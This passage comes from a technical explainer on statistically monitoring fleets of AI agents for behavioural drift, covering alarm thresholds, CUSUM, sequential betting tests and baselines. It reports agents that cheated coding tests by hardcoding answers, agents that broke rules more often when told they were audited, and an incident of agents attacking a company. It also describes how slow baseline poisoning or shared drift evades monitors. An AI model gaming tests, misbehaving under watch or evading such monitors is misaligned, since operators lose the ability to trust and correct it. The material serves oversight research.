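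The verification pair corresponds most closely to the case of the coding agent that stops running its tests, and removing it reduces identification accuracy the least. The evidence for a model's identity is also spread across many groups of related measurements: in a typical correct identification, the most important group supplied only 10 to 12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. An instance that stopped testing but otherwise worked as before would probably still match its own model better than any other. A correct identification is therefore good evidence that the model has not been replaced wholesale, but weak evidence that its behaviour has not drifted.

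To detect drift, the monitor should compare the new sample with the normal spread of the same model's samples, and also check the individual measurements. LIDAR already calculates the necessary distances. Wang and colleagues suggest repeating its probes periodically and treating a sustained deviation as a sign that the model's identity has changed, but their experiments did not test any model before and after a change.

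A match with a different model doesn't prove that the model was replaced, because a new instruction on the provider's side could also make an agent behave more like another model. In a test on six models, an instruction to hide the model's identity left LIDAR's accuracy at 100% under OpenCode but lowered it from 97.2% to 91.7% under mini-swe-agent. The researchers did not test a model that deliberately imitates another or an agent that uses several models at once.

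### Locating a fault with a swap test

If an instance fails its probes, the operator can use a swap test to find out whether the cause is in the endpoint or the configuration. The operator runs the same probes on the suspect endpoint and on a healthy reference endpoint, testing each with both the suspect configuration and a reference configuration. For an open model, the reference endpoint can be a copy that the operator runs. For a closed model, it can be the same version from another provider or the endpoint that serves a healthy peer.

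Suppose a healthy coding agent ends 50% of the probe tasks with a test and the suspect instance does so on 20%. The table shows the main patterns.

| Both reference | Suspect endpoint only | Suspect configuration only | Both suspect | Likely location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | The endpoint: its weights, settings or servers |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | The configuration |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 20% | Both, independently |
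| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | The combination of the two |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Something the probes omit, or an intermittent fault |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Something shared, such as the probe tasks or test environment |

The combination effect is the interaction from the earlier decomposition. It equals the result with both suspect parts, minus each of the two results with only one suspect part, plus the result with neither. In the fourth row, that is 20 − 50 − 50 + 50 = −30 percentage points, so the two parts together do harm that neither does alone. A new model version that misinterprets one tool description could produce this pattern.

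Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences because they combine the chance variation of four results rather than two. With 100 runs per combination and rates near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points for the difference between two combinations and 10 points for the interaction. By the earlier rule of 2.5 standard errors, the operator could reliably detect a difference of about 18 points, but an interaction would need to be about 25 points.

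The operator should alternate between the combinations over the same hours, so that a busy server does not affect only one of them. If the fault is in the configuration, the operator can narrow it down further by replacing one part at a time (the prompt, the tools, the saved memory). The suspect configuration should include a copy of the instance's memory, or the test will miss anything stored there.

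### The Claude faults of 2025

Anthropic's account of August and September 2025 describes three separate infrastructure faults that overlapped, including some of the kind that a swap test could locate and some that it could easily miss. One was the routing error described earlier. Another, the misconfiguration that produced stray Thai or Chinese characters, also caused obvious syntax errors in code. The third involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. This fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

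The corrupted output affected Anthropic's own service but not third-party platforms. A customer with a suspect coding agent could have run its probes through both Anthropic's service and Amazon Bedrock, using the agent's configuration and a plain one on each. With enough requests, the errors should have appeared under both configurations on Anthropic's service and under neither on Bedrock, as in the first row of the table. The model's weights had not changed, so a result that points to the endpoint does not prove that the provider has replaced the model.

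The routing error would have been harder to find at first. At the initial rate of 0.8%, 100 independent requests would have had about a 45% chance of all reaching the right servers. At the peak of 16%, 20 independent requests would have had a 97% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Because follow-up requests tended to reach the same server, the operator would also have needed many separate sessions. Misrouting a small share of requests can still affect many users. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

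The compiler fault depended on how many requests the server processed together and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A probe sent to a test server with little traffic might never have triggered the fault. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

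Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still complete the task. Probes that record stray characters, syntax errors and repeated attempts would have had a better chance of catching them than probes that record only whether the task succeeded. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

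The Claude Code problems of April 2026 would have produced different patterns because they came from the product, not the endpoint. The instruction to write shorter messages would have lowered results with the suspect configuration on either endpoint, as in the second row. However, detecting a drop of 3% would have taken thousands of runs. Probes in fresh sessions would have given normal results in all four combinations despite the bug that wiped the model's earlier reasoning in idle sessions. To find that bug, a probe would have had to start a task, wait more than an hour and then continue it.

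## Setting alarm thresholds for many instances watched over time

Swap tests and investigations take effort, so operators want to start them mostly on instances that have drifted. A low false positive rate does not guarantee this. If a monitor tests 1,000 instances every hour at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it runs 24,000 tests a day and raises about 24 false alarms. If two instances have drifted and the monitor catches 95% of drifted instances, it raises about 1.9 correct alarms, counting each drifted instance once. Only 1.9 / (24 + 1.9), or about 7%, of the alarms are correct.

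To limit the fleet to one false alarm a week, the false positive rate would have to be one in 168,000. If normal scores follow a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 3.1 to 4.4 standard deviations. An instance whose average score has risen by 2 standard deviations would cross the lower threshold in 14% of hourly tests and the higher one in 0.9%. If the hourly scores were independent, the average wait for an alarm would grow from about 7 hours to nearly 5 days.

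### Calibrating a threshold on normal runs

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average, so taking the threshold from data is safer. The operator collects scores from normal runs that were not used to build the baseline, because a baseline fits the runs it was built from unusually well. With 10,000 such scores and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. This method works for any of the deviation scores described earlier.

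Setting an extreme threshold takes a lot of data. Ten exceedances in 10,000 scores are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. At a rate of 6 in a million, a week of hourly scores from the whole fleet would contain only about one exceedance. Any drifted instance in the calibration data would make the threshold less reliable. Two of them would supply 336 of the week's 168,000 scores, probably including the highest, and the threshold would then be too high to detect them.

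Runs from one instance are also not independent, since they share a project, a memory and often a server. Steps within a run are even more dependent on each other. Richard and colleagues point out that each step's output becomes the next step's input, so repeated trials mean something different for a chain of steps than for single answers.

Even weak correlation between runs can make false alarms much more frequent. An instance under scaffold B normally ends 50% of its runs with a test. Over 36 independent runs, its testing rate has a standard error of 8.3 percentage points. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75, and the standard error becomes 13.8 points. An alarm set for a fall of three standard errors, calculated as if the runs were independent, would have a false positive rate of 3.5% instead of 0.13%.

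The operator should hold out whole instances and whole weeks for calibration instead of a random selection of runs. If runs from the same instance and week appear in both the baseline and the calibration data, the calibration scores will be too low, and so will the threshold.

### Matching the normal data to the comparison

The null distribution, which is the distribution of scores when nothing has changed, has to come from the same comparison that the monitor makes in use, including the same sample sizes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. Its monitor, designed for agents at financial institutions, converts an agent's written reasoning into a list of 128 numbers. It averages these lists over a set of approved reference runs (500 for agents in the highest risk tier) and over the latest 100 runs, then measures the angle between the two averages.

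A common way to build the null distribution is to split the reference runs into two halves and compare them many times. For the highest tier, this compares 250 runs with 250. The variance of a comparison between two averages is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size, so the two procedures differ:

split halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

actual comparison: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

Healthy agents therefore look about 1.5 times as far from the reference as the split halves are from each other. For a single measurement, this error would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%. But a distance that combines 128 numbers varies little around its average, so almost every healthy agent exceeds the threshold. In the simulation, the threshold set by splitting the data flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest tier, although the target was 5%.

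Narayanan and Nagaraj instead set thresholds by drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the reference runs, with replacement, and comparing the two. With these thresholds, the monitor flagged all seven drifted agents and none of the ten healthy ones. The method can also lower a threshold. The lowest tier has fewer reference runs than recent runs, and splitting the reference runs had produced a threshold of 0.126 for one drifted agent, which therefore received only a mild warning. The new method gives that agent a threshold of about 0.052.

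The simulation is good evidence that the null distribution must match the comparison, but it shows little about detecting real drift. It used no language model. The researchers generated the lists of numbers and injected drift large enough to put the drifted agents at 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because at the target false-alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 10% for the three tiers, ten healthy agents would produce none about 55% of the time. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their method treats runs as independent, though real runs may not be.

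### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on each separate score is poor at detecting slow or small changes, because it ignores how the instance scored the day before. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

Here yᵢ is the latest deviation in standard deviations, counted as positive in the direction that matters, and k is an allowance that the chart subtracts each time. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum, C, exceeds a limit, h. A healthy instance has an average deviation of zero, so subtracting k keeps bringing the sum back to zero. The sum grows if an instance is always slightly off by more than k.

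The table shows data for an instance under scaffold B that completes 36 runs a day. The expected number of runs that end with a test is 18, with a standard deviation of 3, so y = (18 − tests) / 3. The allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 5.

| Day | Runs with a test | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
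| 6 | 12 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.33 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 13 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 14 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.00 | 6.33 |

The alarm comes on day 10, although no single day was more than two standard deviations from normal. Investigators can also use the chart to estimate roughly when the change began and how large it is. The sum was last at zero on day 2, so the change probably began around day 3. Its estimated size is k + C/N, where N is the number of days since day 2. This gives 0.5 + 6.33/8 = 1.29 standard deviations, or a testing rate of about 39%.

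*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares three methods by the average number of scores before an alarm. All three check for both increases and decreases. The exponentially weighted moving average gives the latest score a weight of 0.2 and the previous average a weight of 0.8.

| Shift in standard deviations | Limit of 3 on each score | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
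| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects small shifts about four times as fast as the simple limit but is slightly slower for very large ones, so operators can run both. After repairing an instance, they can also start the CUSUM sum at half its alarm limit in case the repair did not work. Starting there reduces the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 scores to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 scores to 430.

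According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. The limit depends on the size of the fleet. Tables from the statistical software company SAS give an average of 931 scores between false alarms for a chart that detects changes in one direction, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. With daily scores, 1,000 instances would therefore produce about one false alarm a day. A limit of 6 raises the average to 2,553 scores. If that pattern continues, a limit of about 7 would give one false alarm a week across the fleet, and the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift would grow only from 10 days at a limit of 5 to about 14.

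These figures assume independent scores and an accurate baseline. In the same SAS tables, an expected rate that is too high by a quarter of a standard deviation (about 2 percentage points in this example) cuts the average time between false alarms from 931 days to 142. An expected rate estimated from 576 runs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The baseline also has to stay still while deviations accumulate. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of which had changing answers. Limits fixed at the start raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, so the researchers recalculated the limits from the latest 200 time steps. They then made one agent reply with a meaningless phrase, eventually 75% of the time. The chart easily detected this change when it happened over 10 steps,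 but when it took 800, the limits moved with the behaviour and the chart stayed mostly within them, even though the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the sudden change. The chart measured the whole group and used later data to place earlier points, so it could not yet monitor single instances live.

### Checking the same instance repeatedly

An ordinary statistical test has its stated false positive rate only if the analyst runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Suppose an analyst applies a 5% test to all of an instance's runs so far, and repeats it as more runs arrive. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced checks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

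Sequential tests allow a check after every run. One kind treats the evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the instance has changed. The bets must be fair, so that the gambler's expected wealth does not grow if nothing has changed. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler ever gets rich by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

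To limit the false positive rate to 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20. It can check any number of times because the 5% limit covers all the checks together.

The gambler could bet that the testing rate of the instance under scaffold B has fallen from 50% to 30%. Each run with a test multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and each run without one multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. At a true rate of 50%, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate has fallen to 30%, the wealth reaches $20 after about 36 runs.

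This simple version is slow to detect drift that begins late. The gambler steadily loses money while an instance is healthy, and typically has about $0.00016 left after 100 normal runs. A fall to 30% at that point would take about 142 runs to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts* addresses this by building CUSUM-style procedures from such bets.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls these procedures e-detectors. They can top the wealth back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. With these top-ups, an alarm limit of $1,000 ensures an average of at least 1,000 runs between false alarms, but it no longer caps the chance of ever raising one.

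Sequential tests correct for repeated checking, but they do not remove dependence between runs. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that monitors should model each response as conditional on everything before it, because users, tools and memory feed earlier results into later ones. The bets above are fair only if the chance of a test is 50% whatever happened in previous runs. If a healthy agent skips tests in streaks, the gambler can win during a streak and trigger a false alarm.

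### Separating detectable change from change that matters

With enough data, a test can detect a change too small to matter. To allow for this, Richter, He and colleagues add a tolerance to the betting method in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). They call the task behavioural shift auditing.

The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A scoring function rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers which scores are more typical of the original model, and the next pair of scores, b from the original and b′ from the current model, multiplies the wealth by

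(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference the auditor will accept, measured as the largest average gap such a network could find between the two models' scores. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the gambler cannot expect to profit from an acceptable change.

A tolerance slows detection. For the coding agent, an operator might ignore any testing rate of 45% or more. At 45%, the earlier bets have an average multiplier of 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 1.4 = 1.04, so the monitor divides each multiplier by 1.04. Detecting a fall to 30% then takes about 70 runs instead of 36.

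Richter and colleagues first tested the method with no tolerance. They fine-tuned three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. At a 5% false positive rate and with up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, false alarms stayed below 5%. Each false alarm rate comes from only 24 repetitions, so a single false alarm would make it 4.2%, and the mathematical proof is better evidence than the experiment that the rate stays below 5%.

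The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and it became more toxic each time. One version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. To set a strict tolerance, the researchers measured how much the original model's toxicity scores changed when they altered its temperature and other sampling settings. At the resulting tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five versions every time. It detected them less often as the researchers raised the tolerance towards each version's actual distance from the original.

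In a separate translation experiment, the tolerance was the difference between Llama 3's output with a plain prompt and its output with a few examples. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, and detected the difference in nearly every repetition after 100 prompts. Aya's translations were much better, so the alarm marked an improvement.

Setting the tolerance from a change that people already accept is sensible. For example, an operator of coding agents could use the difference between two approved prompt versions. But for some altered models, the estimated distance kept rising as the researchers added data, so a tolerance based on a small sample may be too strict for a longer test. The method also needs a reliable scoring function, and Richter and colleagues note that it is not designed to find rare changes, such as a backdoor that only one phrase activates.

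If a language model does the scoring, an operator can follow *Who Drifted* (2026) and test this judge sequentially using human ratings, to tell whether the judge or the monitored system has changed.

### Controlling false discoveries across the fleet

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged instances that are healthy. In the opening example it was about 93%. An operator can control this share directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold according to how many instances look unusual at once.

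The procedure starts with a p-value for each instance, which is the chance that a healthy instance would score at least as badly. It ranks the instances from lowest p-value to highest and compares each p-value with a limit equal to the instance's rank times the target false discovery rate, divided by the number of instances. The table shows the five lowest p-values from a weekly test of 1,000 instances, with a target of 10%.

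| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.00110 | 0.0005 |

The monitor finds the last-ranked instance whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that instance and all those ranked before it. If no instance after the third qualifies, it flags three. A fixed threshold of 0.001 would have flagged four, and would flag about one instance a week even when none had drifted. If 50 instances had drifted badly, the limit for the fiftieth would be 0.005, because a few false alarms matter less among 50 correct ones.

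The guarantee applies to one round of testing. When nothing has drifted, each round has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm, so hourly testing could produce false alarms in two or three rounds a day. The guarantee also assumes that the instances' p-values are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

Betting scores avoid the second restriction. The monitor can flag k instances if each has a wealth of at least 1,000 / (0.1 × k) dollars, regardless of how their results depend on one another. A single flagged instance needs $10,000, while ten flagged together need $1,000 each. In the earlier example without a tolerance, an instance whose testing rate fell to 30% would take about 112 runs to reach $10,000, compared with 36 to reach $20.

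### Speed, sensitivity and investigators' time

For a fixed number of false alarms, an operator needs more time to detect a smaller change. The table is for 1,000 instances like the one above, each with 36 independent runs a day, with one false alarm a week allowed across the fleet. It shows the smallest fall from a 50% testing rate that a single test would detect 80% of the time.

| Time between tests | Runs in each test | Smallest fall |
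|---|---|---|
| One day | 36 | 37 points |
| One week | 252 | 12 points |
| Four weeks | 1,008 | 5.5 points |

Tests at several intervals can run side by side if they split the allowance for false alarms between them. CUSUM detects small changes sooner from the same data. With an alarm threshold of about 7, it detects a fall of 8.3 points after about 14 days on average, while the weekly test has a one-in-three chance of detecting it each week, so it takes about three weeks.

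A small second test can save investigators much of their time. In the opening example, the monitor could give the flagged instance 100 probe tasks after each of the 26 daily alarms. If this test has a false positive rate of 1% and detects 90% of drifted instances, about 0.24 false alarms and 1.7 correct ones remain each day, so 88% of the remaining alarms are real. This takes 2,600 probe runs a day and slightly lowers the detection rate. With 100 probes, the test can achieve those error rates for a fall of about 18 points or more. It needs new runs, because reanalysing the same ones would mostly repeat the same mistake.

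The response can also depend on the size of the deviation. DÏoT applies one threshold to packets and another to windows before it raises any alarm, whereas Narayanan and Nagaraj use two thresholds to choose between responses. If a score is above the first threshold but no more than 1.5 times it, a person reviews some of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. A higher score, or a mild warning that lasts too long, takes the agent offline. This keeps most false alarms from interrupting work, but someone still has to review them. At the paper's 5% false-alarm rate for high-risk agents, a fleet of 1,000 would produce about 50 reviews per monitoring period.

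Investigating alarms shows how many were false, but not how many drifted instances the monitor missed. To check for misses, an operator can run a few test instances with a known fault, such as an instruction to skip half the usual tests, and record how long the monitor takes to flag them.

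## Updates, shared shifts and corrupted baselines

Alarm thresholds work only while their baseline is sound. An update can change how every instance of a type behaves. Most of a peer group can change together, so that the group no longer shows what is normal. Faulty behaviour can also become part of the baseline, and the monitor then treats it as normal.

### Versioned baselines

When a company moves its coding agents to a new model version, all of them may start behaving differently, as the Dropcam camera did after its firmware update. Suppose that under the old version, the 500 instances under scaffold B ended 50% of their runs with a test, and under the new one they end 40% that way. Every healthy instance is then about 1.2 standard deviations below the old baseline each day. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 7 would raise an alarm for a typical instance after about 11 days, and eventually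 for nearly all 500.

The monitor needs a separate baseline for each version, labelled with the model identifier, scaffold, prompt template and tools. It scores each run against the baseline for the version that produced it. It should also keep old baselines, because updates may roll out in stages and operators sometimes reverse them.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model (requesting a specific version by name) and logging that name with every decision, to record which version produced each run. But pinning may not be enough, because providers can change the weights, safety policies or servers behind an address without changing the address (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

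*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible case of a silent model update. It studies how AI evaluators affect the preferences of agents that adapt to them. The researchers ran the same experiment eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. A score for the coupling between preferences averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That claim is too strong, because faults at Anthropic in 2025 changed Claude's output without changing the weights, and eight exact zeros could also mean that a new output format broke the scoring. Whatever the cause, a baseline from May would have been wrong in June under the same version name, and fixed probes can reveal such a change.

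### Trial runs and the speed of relearning

A trial run shows how an update changes behaviour before the whole fleet receives it. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests, which allows comparison across versions, and on a fresh set that reflects recent changes in the work. Different outcomes show reviewers which requests to inspect, though they are not necessarily failures. The tutorial on industrial control likewise replays recorded equipment faults at every update, and accepts the update if a separate validator approves the agent's decisions, even if the wording has changed.

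*Test Before You Deploy* adds written contracts with rules, such as that login code must pass its security tests. An automatic gate blocks any update that breaks a rule until somebody reviews it. A contract for the coding agents could set a minimum testing rate for code changes, which, unlike a baseline, would not fall if the agents began to test less.

Recorded tasks cannot cover everything, so the operator can next release the update to part of the fleet. Suppose 50 of the 500 instances receive the new version and the rest keep the old one. If both groups get similar work, a busy server or an unusual week should affect them about equally. With 36 runs per instance each day, and the same correlation as earlier of 0.05 between runs of one instance, one day's data would reliably reveal a difference of about 5 percentage points between the groups.

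The operator should also record what each deployment changed, when it happened, which instances received it and who approved it. An investigator can then check whether a shift began just after a deployment. This evidence is stronger when deployments are rare. An unrelated shift has a one-in-seven chance of beginning within a day after a deployment if the operator deploys weekly, and is certain to if the operator deploys daily.

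Collecting enough data for a new baseline is easy for a large type, since 500 instances complete 18,000 runs a day. A configuration with only one instance would need 16 days to complete 576 runs, which give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Deciding whether the new behaviour is acceptable is harder. A monitor that relearns within a day raises few false alarms after an update, but any fault that came with the update quickly becomes part of the baseline. If the monitor relearns slowly, it keeps raising alarms about healthy instances, and its operators may start to ignore the alarms.

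When a provider releases a new model version, Narayanan and Nagaraj's cautious framework suspends the affected agent, discards its baseline and recent runs, and reinstates it only after a new validation. It allows no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. This may suit a few high-risk agents at a bank, but it could stop a fleet of 1,000 coding agents at once. An operator that can still use the old version can avoid the interruption by keeping it running while validating the new one.

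After relearning, a monitor can have a low false positive rate and still miss faults. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested an attack detector on data from a testbed whose configuration had changed over several years. False alarms increased over time. Recalibrating or retraining kept them low, but the detector then caught only two of six attacks. The paper still describes retraining as the most reliable option. After adopting a new baseline, operators should therefore repeat any tests that use instances with known faults.

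### When most of the peers change

Comparison with peers works well during legitimate updates, because instances that all change together do not stand out. For the same reason, it can miss a shared fault. In the earlier example, nine instances ran under scaffold B. One had a testing rate of 10%, and the others had rates from 44% to 55%. Suppose the instances at 44%, 46% and 48% fall to 8%, 11% and 12%, and later the one at 49% falls to 13%. The table shows how the peer scores change.

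| Instances with low testing rates | Median | MAD | Score of the instance at 10% | Score of the instance at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 3 | −8.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 49% | 6 | −4.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 13% | 5 | −0.4 | 5.0 |

The median barely moves while fewer than half the instances have changed. Once five of the nine have changed, the median reflects the faulty majority, so the monitor flags the healthy instances and passes the faulty ones. If all nine change, it flags none. Using the mean would not solve the problem, because every faulty instance lowers it.

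A monitor can detect a shared shift by comparing the whole group with a recorded reference. This needs little data because a large group's average is precise. For 500 independent instances, one day's average testing rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If a group splits into two clusters, the monitor can report the split and leave investigators to decide which cluster is healthy.

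Most of the agents in a group can misbehave at the same time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Because the attackers made up about 58% of the group, the group's median on any measure that clearly separated them from the rest would have been an attacker's value.

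The proportion of attackers depends on the peer group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same set of experiments, and 700 attackers would be only 3.5% of a group of 20,000. A monitor that used the wider group could have treated them as outliers, while one that grouped agents by whom they communicated with would have compared the attackers mainly with one another.

### Whether agents influence one another

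The standard error of 0.6 points for 500 instances assumes that the instances do not influence one another. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested this assumption with 420 teams of agents. Each team had three agents running the same model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers wrote. Every agent received a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so the agent could pass all the tests only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answer into the code.

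The researchers randomly assigned the fourth member to post that it had cheated and that everyone does, to post that it had left the test failing and explain why, or to stay silent. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
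| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Both overall effects are statistically significant, but DeepSeek accounts for most of each. Qwen's differences are not significant on their own, and Kimi cheated slightly less often with a cheating peer than with a silent one. The Claude agents never cheated, although more than 90% of them read the peer's message. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the message, because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed. Most had written the expected answer into their code before the peer posted anything.

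The evidence that ordinary agents influence one another is much weaker. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another ordinary agent had posted, 30 of the 46 that read such a post cheated, compared with 15 of the 25 that did not read one. Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence of contagion here. Agents in a team with a silent peer cheated about as often as the same models did when working alone. The content of a message therefore seems to matter more than the presence of other agents.

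A shared message would invalidate calculations that treat DeepSeek agents as independent. If half the teams had a cheating peer and half a silent one, the difference between 98.3% and 78.3% would produce a correlation of about 0.10 between teammates' outcomes, twice the value that made false alarms much more frequent in the earlier example. The same message would add no correlation for the Claude models. An operator should therefore record which instances can read the same messages and measure the correlation for each model. The experiment covered only one message per team and one kind of rule, so repeated messages could have a different effect.

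Two predictions about monitoring also failed. The researchers told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat, and expected those agents to make fewer forbidden posts about their own tasks and to report a cheating peer more often. Instead, the share of agents that made such posts rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, while the reporting rate went from 29.0% to 31.0%, which was not a significant increase. Announcing a monitor can therefore change behaviour in unexpected ways, and a baseline recorded before the announcement may no longer apply.

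### Slow change and rolling baselines

A rolling baseline uses only recent behaviour, so it keeps up with changes in the work. It also follows slow drift. If a measurement falls by d each day, the average of the previous W days stays above today's value by

d(W + 1) / 2

This gap stays the same however long the fall continues. Suppose an instance's testing rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, from 50% to 13.5% over a year.

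| Standard of comparison | Gap at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| The previous day | 0.1 points |
| The average of the previous 90 days | About 4.5 points |
| A reference fixed at the start | 36.5 points |

At a rate of 50%, one day's 36 runs have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so neither rolling comparison would show much on any single day. The simulation by Helm and colleagues had the same problem when control limits moved with the behaviour. A fixed reference reveals the accumulated change but becomes outdated as the work changes, so the operator should replace it, but only after someone has reviewed the differences.

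Drift can swing back and forth instead of moving in one direction. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied agents that predict how their surroundings will change, with monitors that looked for unusual prediction errors. These monitors missed disturbances that swung evenly above and below zero. Some fragile agents failed before any internal monitor responded, so the paper recommends also monitoring agents from outside. CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time, had a false positive rate above 95% because normal prediction errors were not stable. The drift was artificial, but the result suggests checking that healthy scores are stable before adding up their deviations.

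### The AEBA proposal

In baseline poisoning, an attacker changes an agent's behaviour in steps too small to raise an alarm, until a harmful action looks normal against the rolling baseline. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes several defences against this and related attacks.

AEBA requires each agent to have a short-term and a long-term baseline, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days. The monitor compares new behaviour with both. A large difference between the two baselines is also a warning, because it suggests that the agent's recent behaviour has moved away from its longer record. Comparing the agent with its peers adds a standard that an attacker cannot change by altering a single agent.

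The system that runs the agent must also record and sign every deployment, including changes of model version. If behaviour shifts abruptly with no signed deployment before it, the monitor raises a warning. Every record contains a sequence number and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous record, so a deleted record leaves a detectable gap.

A recognised authority must sign each peer group's list of members, along with the group's purpose and the dates for which the list is valid. This prevents an agent from falsely claiming to belong to a group with a more permissive baseline.

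These rules leave some difficulties unsolved. The draft does not specify whether the 90-day reference moves forward each day. If it does, it will follow the slow fall in the example above. The draft also does not specify whether a signed deployment restarts the long-term baseline. If the new version lowers the normal testing rate from 50% to 40% and the window keeps moving without a restart, the 90-day average will still be about 47% after 30 days, and healthy instances will look faulty. A signature shows who announced a deployment, but not that it was harmless. Signed membership does not show that the members behave alike or independently, so it offers no protection when most of them change together.

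The proposal is one author's Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the internet standards body, and it has no test results. Its worked example, a sudden burst of unusual payments, does not test the defence against slow poisoning. The first version, from April 2026, has an expiry date of October 17, 2026. Sharif's successor draft, published on August 26, has the same baseline rules and an expiry date of February 27, 2027. The appendix that should define a common format for baseline records is still empty. Sharif also acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect malicious behaviour that has always been part of the baseline.

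### Different behaviour from the same model

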